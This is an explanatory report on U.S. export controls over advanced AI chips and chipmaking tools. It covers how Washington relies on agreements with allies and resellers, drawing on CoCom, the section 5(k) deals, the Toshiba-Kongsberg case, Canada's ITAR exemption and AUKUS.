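# Agreements between governments to match U.S. export controls, stop chip smuggling and bar work with foreign militaries

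## The U.S. export control system and why it depends on other governments

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology leave a country or change hands abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted China's access to the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and to the machines that make them. It has revised the restrictions several times since, mostly to tighten them.

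U.S. companies design most advanced AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make nearly all of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the chips' circuits. Resellers and data centres in Southeast Asia and the Gulf buy the finished chips. The U.S. government has therefore sought agreements in which other governments accept one or more of three obligations. The first is to match U.S. controls in their own law, so that their companies do not backfill, meaning sell China what U.S. companies no longer can. The second is to prevent diversion (sending a chip to a user or country other than the authorised one, including by smuggling) and remote access, in which a restricted company uses chips over a network without possessing them. The third is to restrict dealings with military end users, meaning foreign armed forces, chiefly China's, and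 the organisations that support them.

### Licences, lists and a number for computing power

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what purpose. The exporter applies to BIS. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can each review the application and make an independent recommendation, and disagreements go to a dispute process, according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office. In 2025 BIS processed about 30,500 applications and took an average of 62 days on each, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*.

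BIS sorts destination countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a U.S. arms embargo, including China. BIS also keeps the Entity List of foreign companies, institutions and people that it considers a threat to U.S. security or foreign policy. Exports to them need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. A listed company can set up an unlisted one, so the list needs constant updating, as noted in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July. For AI chips, BIS has a broader rule that applies whether or not the buyer is on the list. Since November 2023, it has required a licence for sales to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country, even if the company itself is elsewhere, such as the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company. BIS (2026) reminded exporters of this rule in May.

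To decide which chips are advanced enough to control, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), the basic step in running a neural network. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) attributes the 2 to the industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately on datasheets, so 2 × MacTOPS may be the speed that the manufacturer advertises. Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from scoring higher just because it works on shorter, less precise numbers.

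Nvidia's specifications put its H200 chip at roughly 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, not counting a shortcut that skips zeros. Its TPP is therefore about 989 × 16, or 15,800. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast, so its TPP is the same. The control on data-centre chips begins at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips that pack enough of that performance into each square millimetre. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. TPP also affects how BIS treats licence applications. Sellers still need a licence to export the H200 to China, but in January 2026 BIS (2026) replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, and gave the H200 as an example.

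### From California to a data centre in Malaysia

Suppose an H200 will end up in a Malaysian data centre. Nvidia's engineers design it in California. The design files are controlled technology, so U.S. law governs their export to a factory in Taiwan. U.S. investigators can demand Nvidia's records and, with a warrant, search its offices without another government's permission.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. U.S. law applies to the finished chip even though it has never been in the United States, because of the foreign direct product rule. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified U.S. technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is such a product. The H200 qualifies on both grounds, because it was designed with American software and is made with American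 machines. For advanced chips, the rule covers shipments to every country. But only Taiwanese officials have the right to enter the factory or open a crate at the port.

TSMC's customer next ships the chip to a reseller in Malaysia. Moving a U.S.-controlled item from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and the EAR apply to it much as they do to an export from the United States. A Malaysian reseller must now be covered by a licence because BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026) lists Malaysia among five countries with a high risk of diversion. Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act of 2010 also applies. Malaysian customs officers can hold and search the shipment, while a BIS officer can ask to see it.

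Then the reseller sells the chip to a data centre a few miles away. The EAR also cover this sale, as a transfer within a country, but no customs officer sees it because the chip doesn't cross a border. Once the chip is running, an engineer in Shenzhen can rent it by the hour without it moving at all. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, describes such cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies. The evidence of who used the chip is in the data centre operator's customer records, and Malaysian authorities hold the power to compel the operator to open them.

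### Where U.S. authority runs out

The United States can write rules about what a Malaysian reseller does in Malaysia, but BIS special agents, who are law enforcement officers in the United States, have no authority of their own to enforce those rules there. Since the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, the standard position in international law has been that a state may not exercise its powers on another's territory without that state's permission.

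BIS can carry out end-use checks, which are visits or inquiries to confirm that an exported item is where the exporter declared and is being used as declared. In the 2025 fiscal year it completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, an average of about 25 per country across all kinds of controlled goods. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped. Officers posted to U.S. embassies and consulates did about 88% of the work. A failed check can support a prosecution. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, by the U.S. law firm Morrison Foerster, recounts the case of ALX Solutions, a California company whose operators allegedly sent AI chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia. The company failed an end-use check in Singapore, and prosecutors cited the failure as one of their red flags. But they could bring charges because the defendants had run the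 business from California. If the defendants had run it from Johor, in Malaysia, Washington could only have used the failed check to blacklist the company.

BIS is also small for the job. GAO counted 585 funded positions in the 2024 fiscal year, 52 of them vacant. The office that handles licensing had 218 positions, one more than in 2013. The agency's 2027 budget request, as summarised on the legal-news site Mondaq, would add nearly 290 enforcement agents and 40 export control officers abroad, though those officers would still need the host government's consent.

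Extraterritorial rules work best against companies with something to lose in the United States. In June 2026 the German engineering group Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for shipping about $72 million worth of foreign-made sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates, which are on the Entity List. The goods came under U.S. law only through the foreign direct product rule (BIS, 2026). The settlement shows that the United States can enforce this rule against a foreign company, although the shipments had gone on from 2020 to 2024. A tiny trading firm with no American assets has much less reason to fear U.S. penalties.

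Larger foreign firms can also avoid U.S. controls by removing U.S. content from their products. Under the EAR's general rule, a foreign-made product bound for China escapes U.S. control if controlled American content makes up no more than a quarter of its value, unless a stricter rule applies. In a similar case in the 2000s, the European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space advertised satellites without parts subject to U.S. arms regulations, so customers could launch them on Chinese rockets. BIS tried to prevent this for chipmaking machines with a rule issued in December 2024. The rule covers specified foreign-made machines that contain any U.S.-origin chip, and it counts any chip made with U.S. equipment as U.S.-origin. In practice that means every chip in the world, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. On paper, then, manufacturers can do little to escape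 the rule by removing U.S. content. But the rule asserts U.S. jurisdiction over products with almost no American value in them, and it does not give BIS more inspectors in Japan or South Korea.

### What allied law allows

If U.S. law is not enough on its own, export controls also depend on what partners' laws permit. The same CSIS paper compared U.S. powers with those of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston wrote it in March 2025 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute.

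| Kind of control | United States | Allies, as of March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed items | Can single out China and cover foreign-made goods | Can list chips and machines on their own authority; no real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule; no China-wide controls on advanced chips, except in part in Taiwan |
| Named users | Entity List | EU: none outside sanctions law. Japan: a list limited to weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. South Korea and Taiwan: powers narrower than the U.S. ones |
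| Uses of unlisted items | Includes making advanced chips in China | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses, with one untested EU power over cyber-surveillance |
| Services by citizens and companies | Licence needed to support advanced chip production in China | Weapons of mass destruction only |

These gaps arose because allied systems grew out of four multilateral regimes chiefly concerned with weapons of mass destruction. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the regime most relevant to chips, usually adds items once a year and requires consensus among its members, which include Russia. Adding an item can take three years. The arrangement's founding document also rules out targeting any state or group of states.

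The first row of the table matters most for recent agreements because it lists a power that allies do have. EU law lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security, and the Netherlands used that clause in June 2023 to require licences for chipmaking machines. Japan used a 1949 statute to control 23 types of machine. CSIS therefore concludes that a lack of legal authority does not fully explain why allied controls came late and stayed weaker. Allies' capacity to enforce controls and willingness to act also mattered. Dutch and Japanese controls took effect months after the two governments announced them, which gave China time to buy more chipmaking equipment. Its imports of that equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023.

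A list of items is nonetheless a weak tool by itself. When Japan began to require licences for certain chemicals going to South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms legally moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which Japanese law did not cover. This defeated much of the purpose of the licence requirement. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, complained to the Senate in 2023 that the reported deal with the Netherlands and Japan left Dutch and Japanese engineers free to support advanced chip production in China, work for which Americans needed a licence. He also complained that the deal included nothing like the Entity List.

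Some of this has changed. Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its own list of restricted users in June 2025. The comparison also leaves out Malaysia, Singapore and the Gulf states, which matter for reselling and hosting chips rather than making them.

### What kind of promise a partner makes

Governments can record these obligations in several legal forms, and the form determines what happens when one side changes its mind.

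| Form | Does it bind under international law? | Does it need a legislature? |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Yes | In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present; in most partner countries, parliament |
| Executive agreement | Yes | No Senate treaty vote, though some rest on a statute or a majority vote in Congress; the partner's constitution may require its parliament's approval |
| Memorandum of understanding | Usually not | Usually not |
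| Unpublished understanding | Usually not | Usually not |
| Government assurance | Only if the government meant to bind itself | Usually not |

A document's title does not determine whether it is legally binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement because of what they contained. A memorandum may therefore be binding if it repeatedly uses "shall", and a document called an agreement may not be if it mostly says what each government "intends to" do.

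The United States has made little use of treaties in recent years. The Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, which President Trump's administration began to conclude in 2025 without a Senate treaty vote, require partners to align with U.S. controls and coordinate on enforcement, according to BIS. By contrast, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan never published a text of their arrangement, and two years later CSIS was still calling it a "reported" deal. Outsiders could judge it only by the regulations that followed.

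A government assurance is a formal promise about how a partner will protect and use imported technology. It works mainly because the United States gives something in return and can take it back. In July 2026, for example, BIS (2026) granted the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies licence-free access to advanced chips, consistent with a cooperation framework the two countries agreed in May 2025. BIS can amend the rule granting that access without a court ruling that the Emirates broke a promise.

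Even a binding agreement does not usually set the rules for what a company may ship. The partner government needs its own law to do that, so the gaps that CSIS found matter in practice. The Dutch government could require export licences for chipmaking machines by ministerial regulation. Carrying out a European promise to copy the Entity List would require either new legislation or a sanctions decision, and EU sanctions need the agreement of all 27 member states.

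## Cold War agreements: CoCom and the deals with neutral countries

After the Second World War, Western Europe made many of the machines that the United States did not want the Soviet Union to have. To keep its allies from supplying what it withheld, the U.S. government persuaded them to form the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), whose members agreed on the goods they would keep from the Soviet bloc and China. CoCom began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Canada, West Germany, Japan and most of the rest of NATO had joined by 1953.

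CoCom was not based on a treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment, in its 1979 study for Congress, *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, doubted that the founders had ever written down their understanding. Several of them found secrecy convenient. West German officials told the office that a formal CoCom would probably collapse, because France would not acknowledge it publicly and national parliaments would have to debate the embargo.

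### Shared lists and a veto

CoCom members kept three lists, covering munitions, nuclear items and industrial goods with a possible military use, such as computers and jet engines. Most arguments were about the industrial goods. Members embargoed some of these goods, allowed others in limited quantities, and allowed others only if the exporting government monitored how the buyer used them. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then fell to 118 by July 1958.

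A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied to its own government. If that government supported the sale, it asked for an exception at the delegates' weekly meeting in Paris. A single objection could block the request, but most went through. In 1977, members considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31, and the United States had objected to 30 of those. The United States also submitted 419 of the requests, probably because its companies led the world in computers.

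CoCom could not inspect a factory or punish anyone, so members wrote its control lists into their own law and prosecuted their own companies. A government could also override CoCom's refusal of a sale by declaring a national interest. One State Department official counted about 12 such cases in 30 years, but the Office of Technology Assessment found that governments far more often did not submit awkward sales to CoCom.

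At first, American aid held CoCom together. U.S. aid to Western Europe was almost $6.3 billion in 1949, while the region's trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act, the United States could cut off aid to a country that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. It never did, and by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. Even so, CoCom lasted almost four more decades.

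### Chip factories for Poland

A French request shows how the veto worked between allies. In June 1970 France asked for approval to help Poland manufacture integrated circuits, the chips that were then replacing separate transistors, and the United States objected in October. France responded by inviting American experts to a plant in Grenoble, according to *French Proposal to Manufacture Integrated Circuits in Poland*, a 1971 White House memorandum that the CIA later released. The plant had one production line for military-quality chips and another for civilian ones, and the French said Poland would get a copy of the civilian line. In 1971 Britain submitted a similar proposal from the electronics company Ferranti, and the United States objected to that too.

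Both governments then bypassed their delegates. The British prime minister, Edward Heath, raised the matter with President Nixon, and the French foreign minister wrote to Washington. In March 1972 a committee of senior U.S. officials set out the choice for Nixon. Its acting chairman, Nathaniel Samuels, wrote in *Memorandum From the Acting Chairman of the National Security Council Under Secretaries Committee* that the French contract was worth $7–8 million and the British one $6 million. Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union could make integrated circuits in laboratories and pilot plants but had failed to mass-produce them, and were at least five years behind the United States. The allies argued that Poland would achieve mass production on its own within several years, and that it was safer to help under agreed conditions.

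Samuels was not much impressed by the allies' commercial case, since the orders were small for both companies. The larger worry was that the allies would go ahead anyway. In 1969 France had refused even to submit a similar project in Romania to CoCom, and Britain had now hinted that it might issue a licence in violation of the rules. The State Department wanted to approve the sales in return for Polish assurances. The Commerce Department preferred to refuse the factories and sell more finished chips. The Defense Department wanted to refuse the sales and rely as little as possible on other governments' assurances.

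On 29 March, two days before France's deadline for signing its contract, Nixon withdrew the objection. Kissinger, in a *Letter From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told the French that Poland must first promise not to pass on the technology, and not to export the chips to other communist countries without permission. Heath answered the next day that the promise about the chips would be hard to get. In his reply of 4 April, *Message From President Nixon to British Prime Minister Heath* (1972), Nixon referred the question of assurances to CoCom.

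The veto had gained the United States a 21-month delay and a set of conditions that one of the sellers doubted it could meet. By 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment thought that French semiconductor technology sold to Poland had probably already helped Soviet chipmaking. Nixon had ordered a review of CoCom on the day he dropped the veto. Johnson (1973) reported in *Memorandum From the Acting Chairman of the National Security Council* that the agencies agreed the system had been effective and rejected replacing it with American controls and bilateral understandings. They also agreed that friction with the other members threatened its future.

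### Section 5(k) and the neutral countries

CoCom had no power over suppliers in non-member countries. In 1983 GAO described a case in which the Commerce Department sent a technician to Switzerland to compare Swiss and American grinding machines used to make miniature bearings. The technician found them equally good, so the Defense Department dropped its objection to the sale of the American machines. It did not consider whether the Swiss might be persuaded to withhold theirs too.

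Section 5(k) of the Export Administration Act put the State Department in charge of negotiating with countries outside CoCom and gave the U.S. government an incentive to offer them. If a country agreed to restrictions "comparable in practice" to CoCom's, the Commerce Department had to treat exports to it like exports to a CoCom member, according to the US Code's *National security controls* (2015). The law also let companies reexport U.S. goods to such a country without U.S. permission, except for supercomputers and a few other sensitive categories.

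CoCom members settled on five things to ask of these countries, which the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) lists:

- import certificates and proof of delivery, so that the exporting government knew where goods had gone
- control over reexports of listed goods that came from CoCom countries
- control over exports of the same kinds of goods made at home
- cooperation with end-use checks, before and after shipment
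- cooperation in enforcement, including in free-trade zones and on goods in transit

U.S. officials granted the rewards a few at a time, as a partner put these measures in place. There were nine rewards, one of which was not yet available to any country outside CoCom.

| Country | First benefit | Position in late 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | June 1986 | All eight available benefits |
| Sweden | July 1987 | Three |
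| Finland | August 1987 | All eight |
| Singapore | October 1987 | Two |
| Austria | December 1987 | Four, with the rest expected by the end of the year |
| South Korea | None yet | Signed a memorandum in 1987, which its parliament ratified in 1989; two benefits due |

Hong Kong, then a British colony, does not appear among the recipients. In the mid-1980s a CoCom subcommittee had classed it among the places that members knew too little about, and it gained cooperating status only in the 1990s.

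Under the full package, American suppliers could ship many controlled goods to Swiss and Finnish buyers without applying for individual licences. Where a licence was still necessary, the Commerce Department had to process the application within 15 days, or 30 if it asked for an extension. The buyers could also resell most U.S. goods to CoCom countries, and less sensitive ones to China, without U.S. permission. Sweden and Singapore got much less. Their benefits mainly covered less sensitive goods and sales to government bodies, and the National Academies did not include any of these among the few benefits it considered significantly valuable.

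The neutral countries' commitments were limited too. According to another National Academies study, *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987), the European neutrals as a group agreed to control selected goods from CoCom countries and to coordinate with the country of origin. In most cases they did not agree to control goods their own companies made. Under such a deal, a Swiss company would need permission to send an American grinder on to Moscow, but could probably still sell the Soviet Union a Swiss one. None of the agreements concluded by 1987 came close to meeting all the U.S. criteria.

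Part of the reason was that the United States was almost alone in offering anything. Most CoCom members rarely restricted trade with the neutrals, so they had no privileges to grant or penalties to threaten. Some were also reluctant to press the neutrals for promises they considered extraterritorial. The United States was also slow to grant its largest reward, license-free exports. In 1988 Congress told the Commerce Department to identify which CoCom members and 5(k) countries had effective control systems, and to end licensing for exports to them, with limited exceptions. By 1991 the government had not certified any country, including its allies.

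The special status continued after CoCom ended. A U.S. rule from July 2005 still exempted "cooperating" countries from new licence requirements for certain sensors and cameras (Federal Register, 2005).

### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the quiet propellers

CoCom relied on national enforcement, which failed most publicly over a sale of machine tools. In 1980 the Soviet Union wanted machines that could cut submarine propellers smooth enough to make very little noise. CoCom barred the sale of milling machines with more than two axes (directions in which the machine can move or turn while cutting). Tekmashimport, a Soviet trading organisation with links to the KGB, approached a small Japanese trading company, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba Corporation.

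According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), the Soviets obtained four nine-axis machines in April 1981 for $17.4 million. Each stood two storeys high and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied the computers that controlled them, along with software. Four five-axis machines followed in 1983 for $10.7 million, and all eight went to Leningrad.

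Both companies obtained their governments' approval by lying. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that the first four machines were a simpler model for a civilian electricity project, and disguised the later ones as drilling machines. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that its computers were for less advanced machinery. Since the paperwork described goods that CoCom did not ban, neither government had reason to request an exception in Paris, and the other members had no chance to object.

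Accounts of the discovery differ. In one, an employee of the Japanese trading company tried to blackmail colleagues and Toshiba Machine, then informed CoCom. In the other, the U.S. Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and looked for the cause. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the CIA's own journal, shows how long it took to get Japan to act. U.S. officials presented intelligence to Tokyo in the first half of 1986 and gave more detail that December. Japan rejected it both times, the second time using information from Toshiba. In January 1987 the United States took the case to a high-level CoCom meeting. Norway soon began a serious investigation and admitted the violation. Japan opened an inquiry only in April, after the story reached the American press and Congress took an interest, and admitted the violation between May and July.

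Japan then barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million, though it later lifted the ban for China. The criminal case was much weaker because a three-year time limit had run out on the sale of the machines, so prosecutors could charge the company only over parts and software it supplied afterwards. In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined it about $15,700 and gave two executives suspended sentences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Japan extended the time limit to five years, toughened the criminal penalties and doubled the number of investigators monitoring sensitive exports, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba* reported. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, charged its manager and passed a new export control act in December 1987. But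 the parent company's ties to the Norwegian state made investigators reluctant to establish what its management had known.

Congress wanted to impose its own penalties. The Senate voted to ban imports of all Toshiba goods, while the Reagan administration argued that sanctions would do more harm than good. The trade law of August 1988 was a compromise. For three years it barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company and, with exceptions, barred the U.S. government from buying from either parent group. Toshiba Corporation could still sell televisions and computers to American consumers. The Japanese government called the sanctions deplorable and said that stopping sensitive exports was its own responsibility. It had already revised its procedures by then, so the sanctions cannot have caused those reforms. The threat of sanctions may have, since Japan made the changes in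 the same months that both houses of Congress were voting for penalties.

It is still unclear how much damage the machines did. King's College London cites allegations that put the cost to the U.S. Navy between $1 billion and $100 billion, a range too wide to be very useful. U.S. officials contradicted one another on whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the sale. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reported in 1987 that the company claimed the Soviets already had comparable French equipment. Both sides had an interest in the answer. According to the CIA article, many in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's findings to argue for much more spending on submarines. The machines were clearly suited to making quieter propellers and the companies clearly broke the rules, but it is much less certain that the Soviet navy would have stayed noisy without them.

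The scandal pushed CoCom to look at how its members controlled exports at home. In January 1988 it set up a working group on a common standard for licensing and enforcement, and in June 1990 members promised to meet that standard in full by April 1991.

### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement has no veto

By then the threat that had united them was fading. In June 1990 members agreed to draw up a new "core list" of industrial goods and to relax some controls on Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Western governments wanted Russia's help in keeping weapons technology from other countries. Britain insisted on involving the Russians from the beginning in designing a new body, according to NonProArchive's *Pages 49-50 from FCO 177-1357* (2023), a summary of a British government file. Members dissolved CoCom on 31 March 1994, according to the Bureau of Export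 Administration (1994), the predecessor of BIS. In July 1996 Russia was among the 33 countries that approved CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement.

A veto over individual sales had made sense among governments that agreed on which countries to deny. With Russia as a member, it would have let Russia block American exports and the United States block Russian arms sales. Wassenaar members therefore make their own licensing decisions and exchange information about exports to countries outside the arrangement. They need consensus only to change the shared list, so Russia cannot block a Dutch sale to China but can keep a new kind of Dutch machine off the list.

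The Wassenaar Arrangement can still produce new controls. BIS adopted several that members had agreed at their 2018 meeting (*Implementation of Certain New Controls on Emerging Technologies Agreed at Wassenaar Arrangement*, 2019). Controlling AI chips this way is harder, because the arrangement is not allowed to single out China and because the United States has had little hope of Russia's agreement since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Even a unanimous decision would not bind Taiwan, Malaysia, Singapore or the United Arab Emirates, which are not members. Some older controls on chipmaking have also weakened. In 2015 BIS relaxed its controls on plasma etching machines, which carve circuits into silicon, after assessing what was available from foreign suppliers.

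### How far the comparison with China holds

The Jamestown Foundation (2023) called for a new CoCom aimed at China, with effective enforcement, but conceded that China's place in the world economy makes the task far more complex. CoCom's task was easier because its members largely agreed about the threat and had less trade to lose than today's partners do.

The 1987 National Academies panel found that nobody in the alliance had seriously disputed that Western technology made the Soviet military more dangerous. Members argued over how much to control and how. Their view of China changed more. They restricted exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union during the Korean War, treated the two countries alike from 1957, and gave China easier terms in 1985.

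Trade with the Soviet bloc caused more trouble for CoCom than its size would suggest. Britain needed Soviet timber to build houses after the war and could pay for it with machinery, according to *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a history of British export controls. In the Polish case, two close allies were prepared to defy CoCom over contracts worth less than $10 million each. The Dutch and Japanese governments now have far more reason to resist controls, because China is one of the biggest customers of their companies that make chipmaking machines.

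The section 5(k) agreements may be a better guide to some of today's negotiations, because those partners had not signed up to CoCom's aims. A CoCom subcommittee classed Sweden, Switzerland and Austria as neutrals that did not share its objectives but applied some controls. It grouped Singapore with Malaysia and India, which applied few or none. The United States still reached agreements with the three neutrals and Singapore by offering easier access to its technology. The European neutrals mainly agreed to control other countries' goods passing through their territory, and seldom the goods they made themselves. Such a promise would cover most of the physical smuggling problem in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, which resell and host chips designed elsewhere, but would do little about the lithography machines that the Netherlands makes itself.

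## Exempting countries whose controls are judged comparable

The section 5(k) deals gave neutral countries easier access to American technology once their controls were comparable in practice to CoCom's. U.S. law still provides for this exchange, now mostly with allies. Washington sets a standard, a partner government changes its law to meet it, and Washington lifts licence requirements for that country if it judges the change good enough. The partner's companies wait less for American goods, and the United States gets help with enforcement abroad.

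The United States decides for itself whether a partner's controls are comparable, without a joint committee or arbitrator. For weapons, Congress has set the standard in statute, and the president certifies to Congress that a country meets it. For dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, BIS keeps lists of exempt countries in its regulations and can amend them itself.

### How Canada lost part of its exemption

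The State Department licenses exports of weapons and military technology under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Canada has been exempt from many of these licences since 1954. A U.S. company that uses the exemption must register with the State Department, check that the item qualifies and tell the Canadian buyer not to send it elsewhere without U.S. approval. The company therefore does much of the vetting that a licensing officer would otherwise do.

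Smugglers had noticed the exemption by the late 1990s. GAO's *Defense Trade* (2002) summarises 19 criminal investigations and seizures connected with it. Three were completed diversions, to China, Iran and Pakistan, and the rest were attempts or technical violations. A Chinese national set up a Canadian company, used the exemption to buy a long-range infrared camera, shipped it to China and then ordered 400 more. An Iranian intelligence group set up another company in Canada to buy parts for Hawk missile systems. The U.S. government sought extradition in that case but failed, and a court eventually dismissed the charges.

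In April 1999 the U.S. State Department (1999) removed firearms, their ammunition and several other kinds of equipment from Canada's exemption. Negotiations with Canada lasted more than two years, partly because Canadian law didn't control everything on the U.S. Munitions List, the ITAR's list of military items. Radiation-hardened circuits and equipment for testing nuclear weapons, for example, could leave Canada without a Canadian licence. Canada extended its controls to the whole U.S. list, required U.S. approval before anyone reexported American items or passed them to another user in Canada, and created a register of people and companies allowed to handle them. The register, called the Controlled Goods Program, took effect on 30 April 2001, and the United States widened the exemption a month later, according to the Government of Canada's *Key events that shaped the Controlled Goods Program*.

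Canada regained its exemption for commercial communications satellites and some rockets, but not for firearms. At the same time, the State Department stopped exempting most military night-vision equipment and aircraft still in development. Canada's exemption remains in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026).

Changing Canadian law did little to improve enforcement on the American side of the border. U.S. Customs officials told GAO that they inspected less than 1% of exports. About 400 of some 7,500 inspectors worked on exports, at 301 ports, and at one port nobody inspected exports when the only export inspector was off duty. Exporters also had trouble finding out what the exemption covered. The State Department twice told Customs that a company could ship smokeless ammunition powder without a licence, then decided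 that a later shipment needed one. Prosecutions were difficult too. A licence application records what the exporter said it was selling and to whom, but exempt exports required no application, and the government often lacked the documents to prove that an exporter had meant to break the law.

### The standard for AUKUS

In 2000 the U.S. government proposed similar exemptions for other allies and opened talks with Britain and Australia. Congress insisted that a partner sign a binding agreement and change its law to get any new exemption. Treaties with the two countries, which took effect in 2012 and 2013, exempted certain commercial transfers between approved users. A broader exemption came only after the three governments announced in 2021 AUKUS, a security partnership to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines and develop other military technology together.

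In December 2023 Congress gave the president 120 days to decide whether Australia and Britain had export controls comparable to those of the United States. Under the U.S. Code, each country had to have:

- conditions on the handling of American military items, including U.S. approval before any reexport to a third country
- binding promises from every user about what they would do with the items and whom they would pass them to
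- a watchlist of suspect parties, and full cooperation with U.S. law enforcement
- a control list covering everything that would move under the exemption
- controls on technology sent electronically or in other intangible forms
- controls on sharing unclassified military information with foreign nationals
- penalties for violations

Each country also had to control military training and give the United States a comparable exemption from its own licensing. The general standard for other countries also requires controls on arms brokering and cooperation against third countries' efforts to acquire weapons, but Congress left both out of the AUKUS test.

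Australia met the test by amending its Defence Trade Controls Act in 2024. Until then, Australian law had mainly controlled what left the country. The amendments created three offences, with prison terms of up to ten years. The first covers giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside Australia without a permit. The second covers passing on controlled goods or technology after they have left Australia, much as U.S. reexport rules do. The third covers providing foreigners with services related to military goods. The amended act exempts many transfers to Britain and the United States from these requirements. Parliament also passed a separate law on former defence staff who work for foreign militaries.

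These changes were not enough for the State Department to certify the two countries by the first deadline. In April 2024 it only reported their progress to Congress, according to *When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?* (Harris 2024). The statute required the president to reassess the countries at least every 120 days and to tell Congress what each still had to do. Certification came in August 2024, and the exemption took effect on 1 September.

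The president can also suspend the exemption if Australia or Britain no longer has comparable controls and a substantial change in circumstances makes suspension necessary to protect vital American interests. The president can do the same if either country stops exempting the United States. In both cases the president must justify the decision to Congress in writing, and the 120-day reviews begin again. A partner can therefore lose the exemption for changing its law, but one diverted shipment is not among the grounds listed in the statute.

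### What the AUKUS exemption covers

Under the final rule, published in the Federal Register (2025), an American company can send a radar part to a supplier in Adelaide without a licence if the part is not on the Excluded Technology List, the transfer stays within the three countries, the company has registered with the State Department, and the supplier is an Authorized User, meaning that both governments have vetted it. The rule also requires the sale to fall below the value at which Congress must receive notice, although the 2026 defence act had already abolished that notice for exempt transfers when the rule came out.

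The excluded list covers much of what the United States guards most closely, including many missile technologies, launchers for shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, classified countermeasures and know-how for designing and building crewed submarines. The State Department shortened its first draft of the list after complaints, according to the US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024). It dropped a separate exclusion for source code and stopped excluding flight-control systems for unmanned aircraft, but added some classified intelligence equipment after consulting the Defense Department. One commenter objected that the submarine entry would disrupt the work AUKUS was set up to do. The department kept the entry, saying officials still needed to review those transfers.

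According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Access Types* (2024), a company can register for exemptions from Australian law alone or for the ITAR exemption as well. Even when it uses an Australian exemption, it must notify the department before each export or supply.

Before the change, the United States issued about 3,800 defence export licences a year for Australia, and some took up to 18 months, according to The Star's *Australia, Britain, US drop defence trade barriers to propel AUKUS* (2024). Officials expected 70% of ITAR exports to Australia to become licence-free. Early use was modest. Defence Connect's *Industry uplift underway during export licence-free environment with UK, US* (2025) reported that in less than six months, more than 210 Australian companies gained access and made over A$25 million in licence-free exports to Britain and the United States. By December 2025,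 Australia and Britain had more than 700 Authorized Users.

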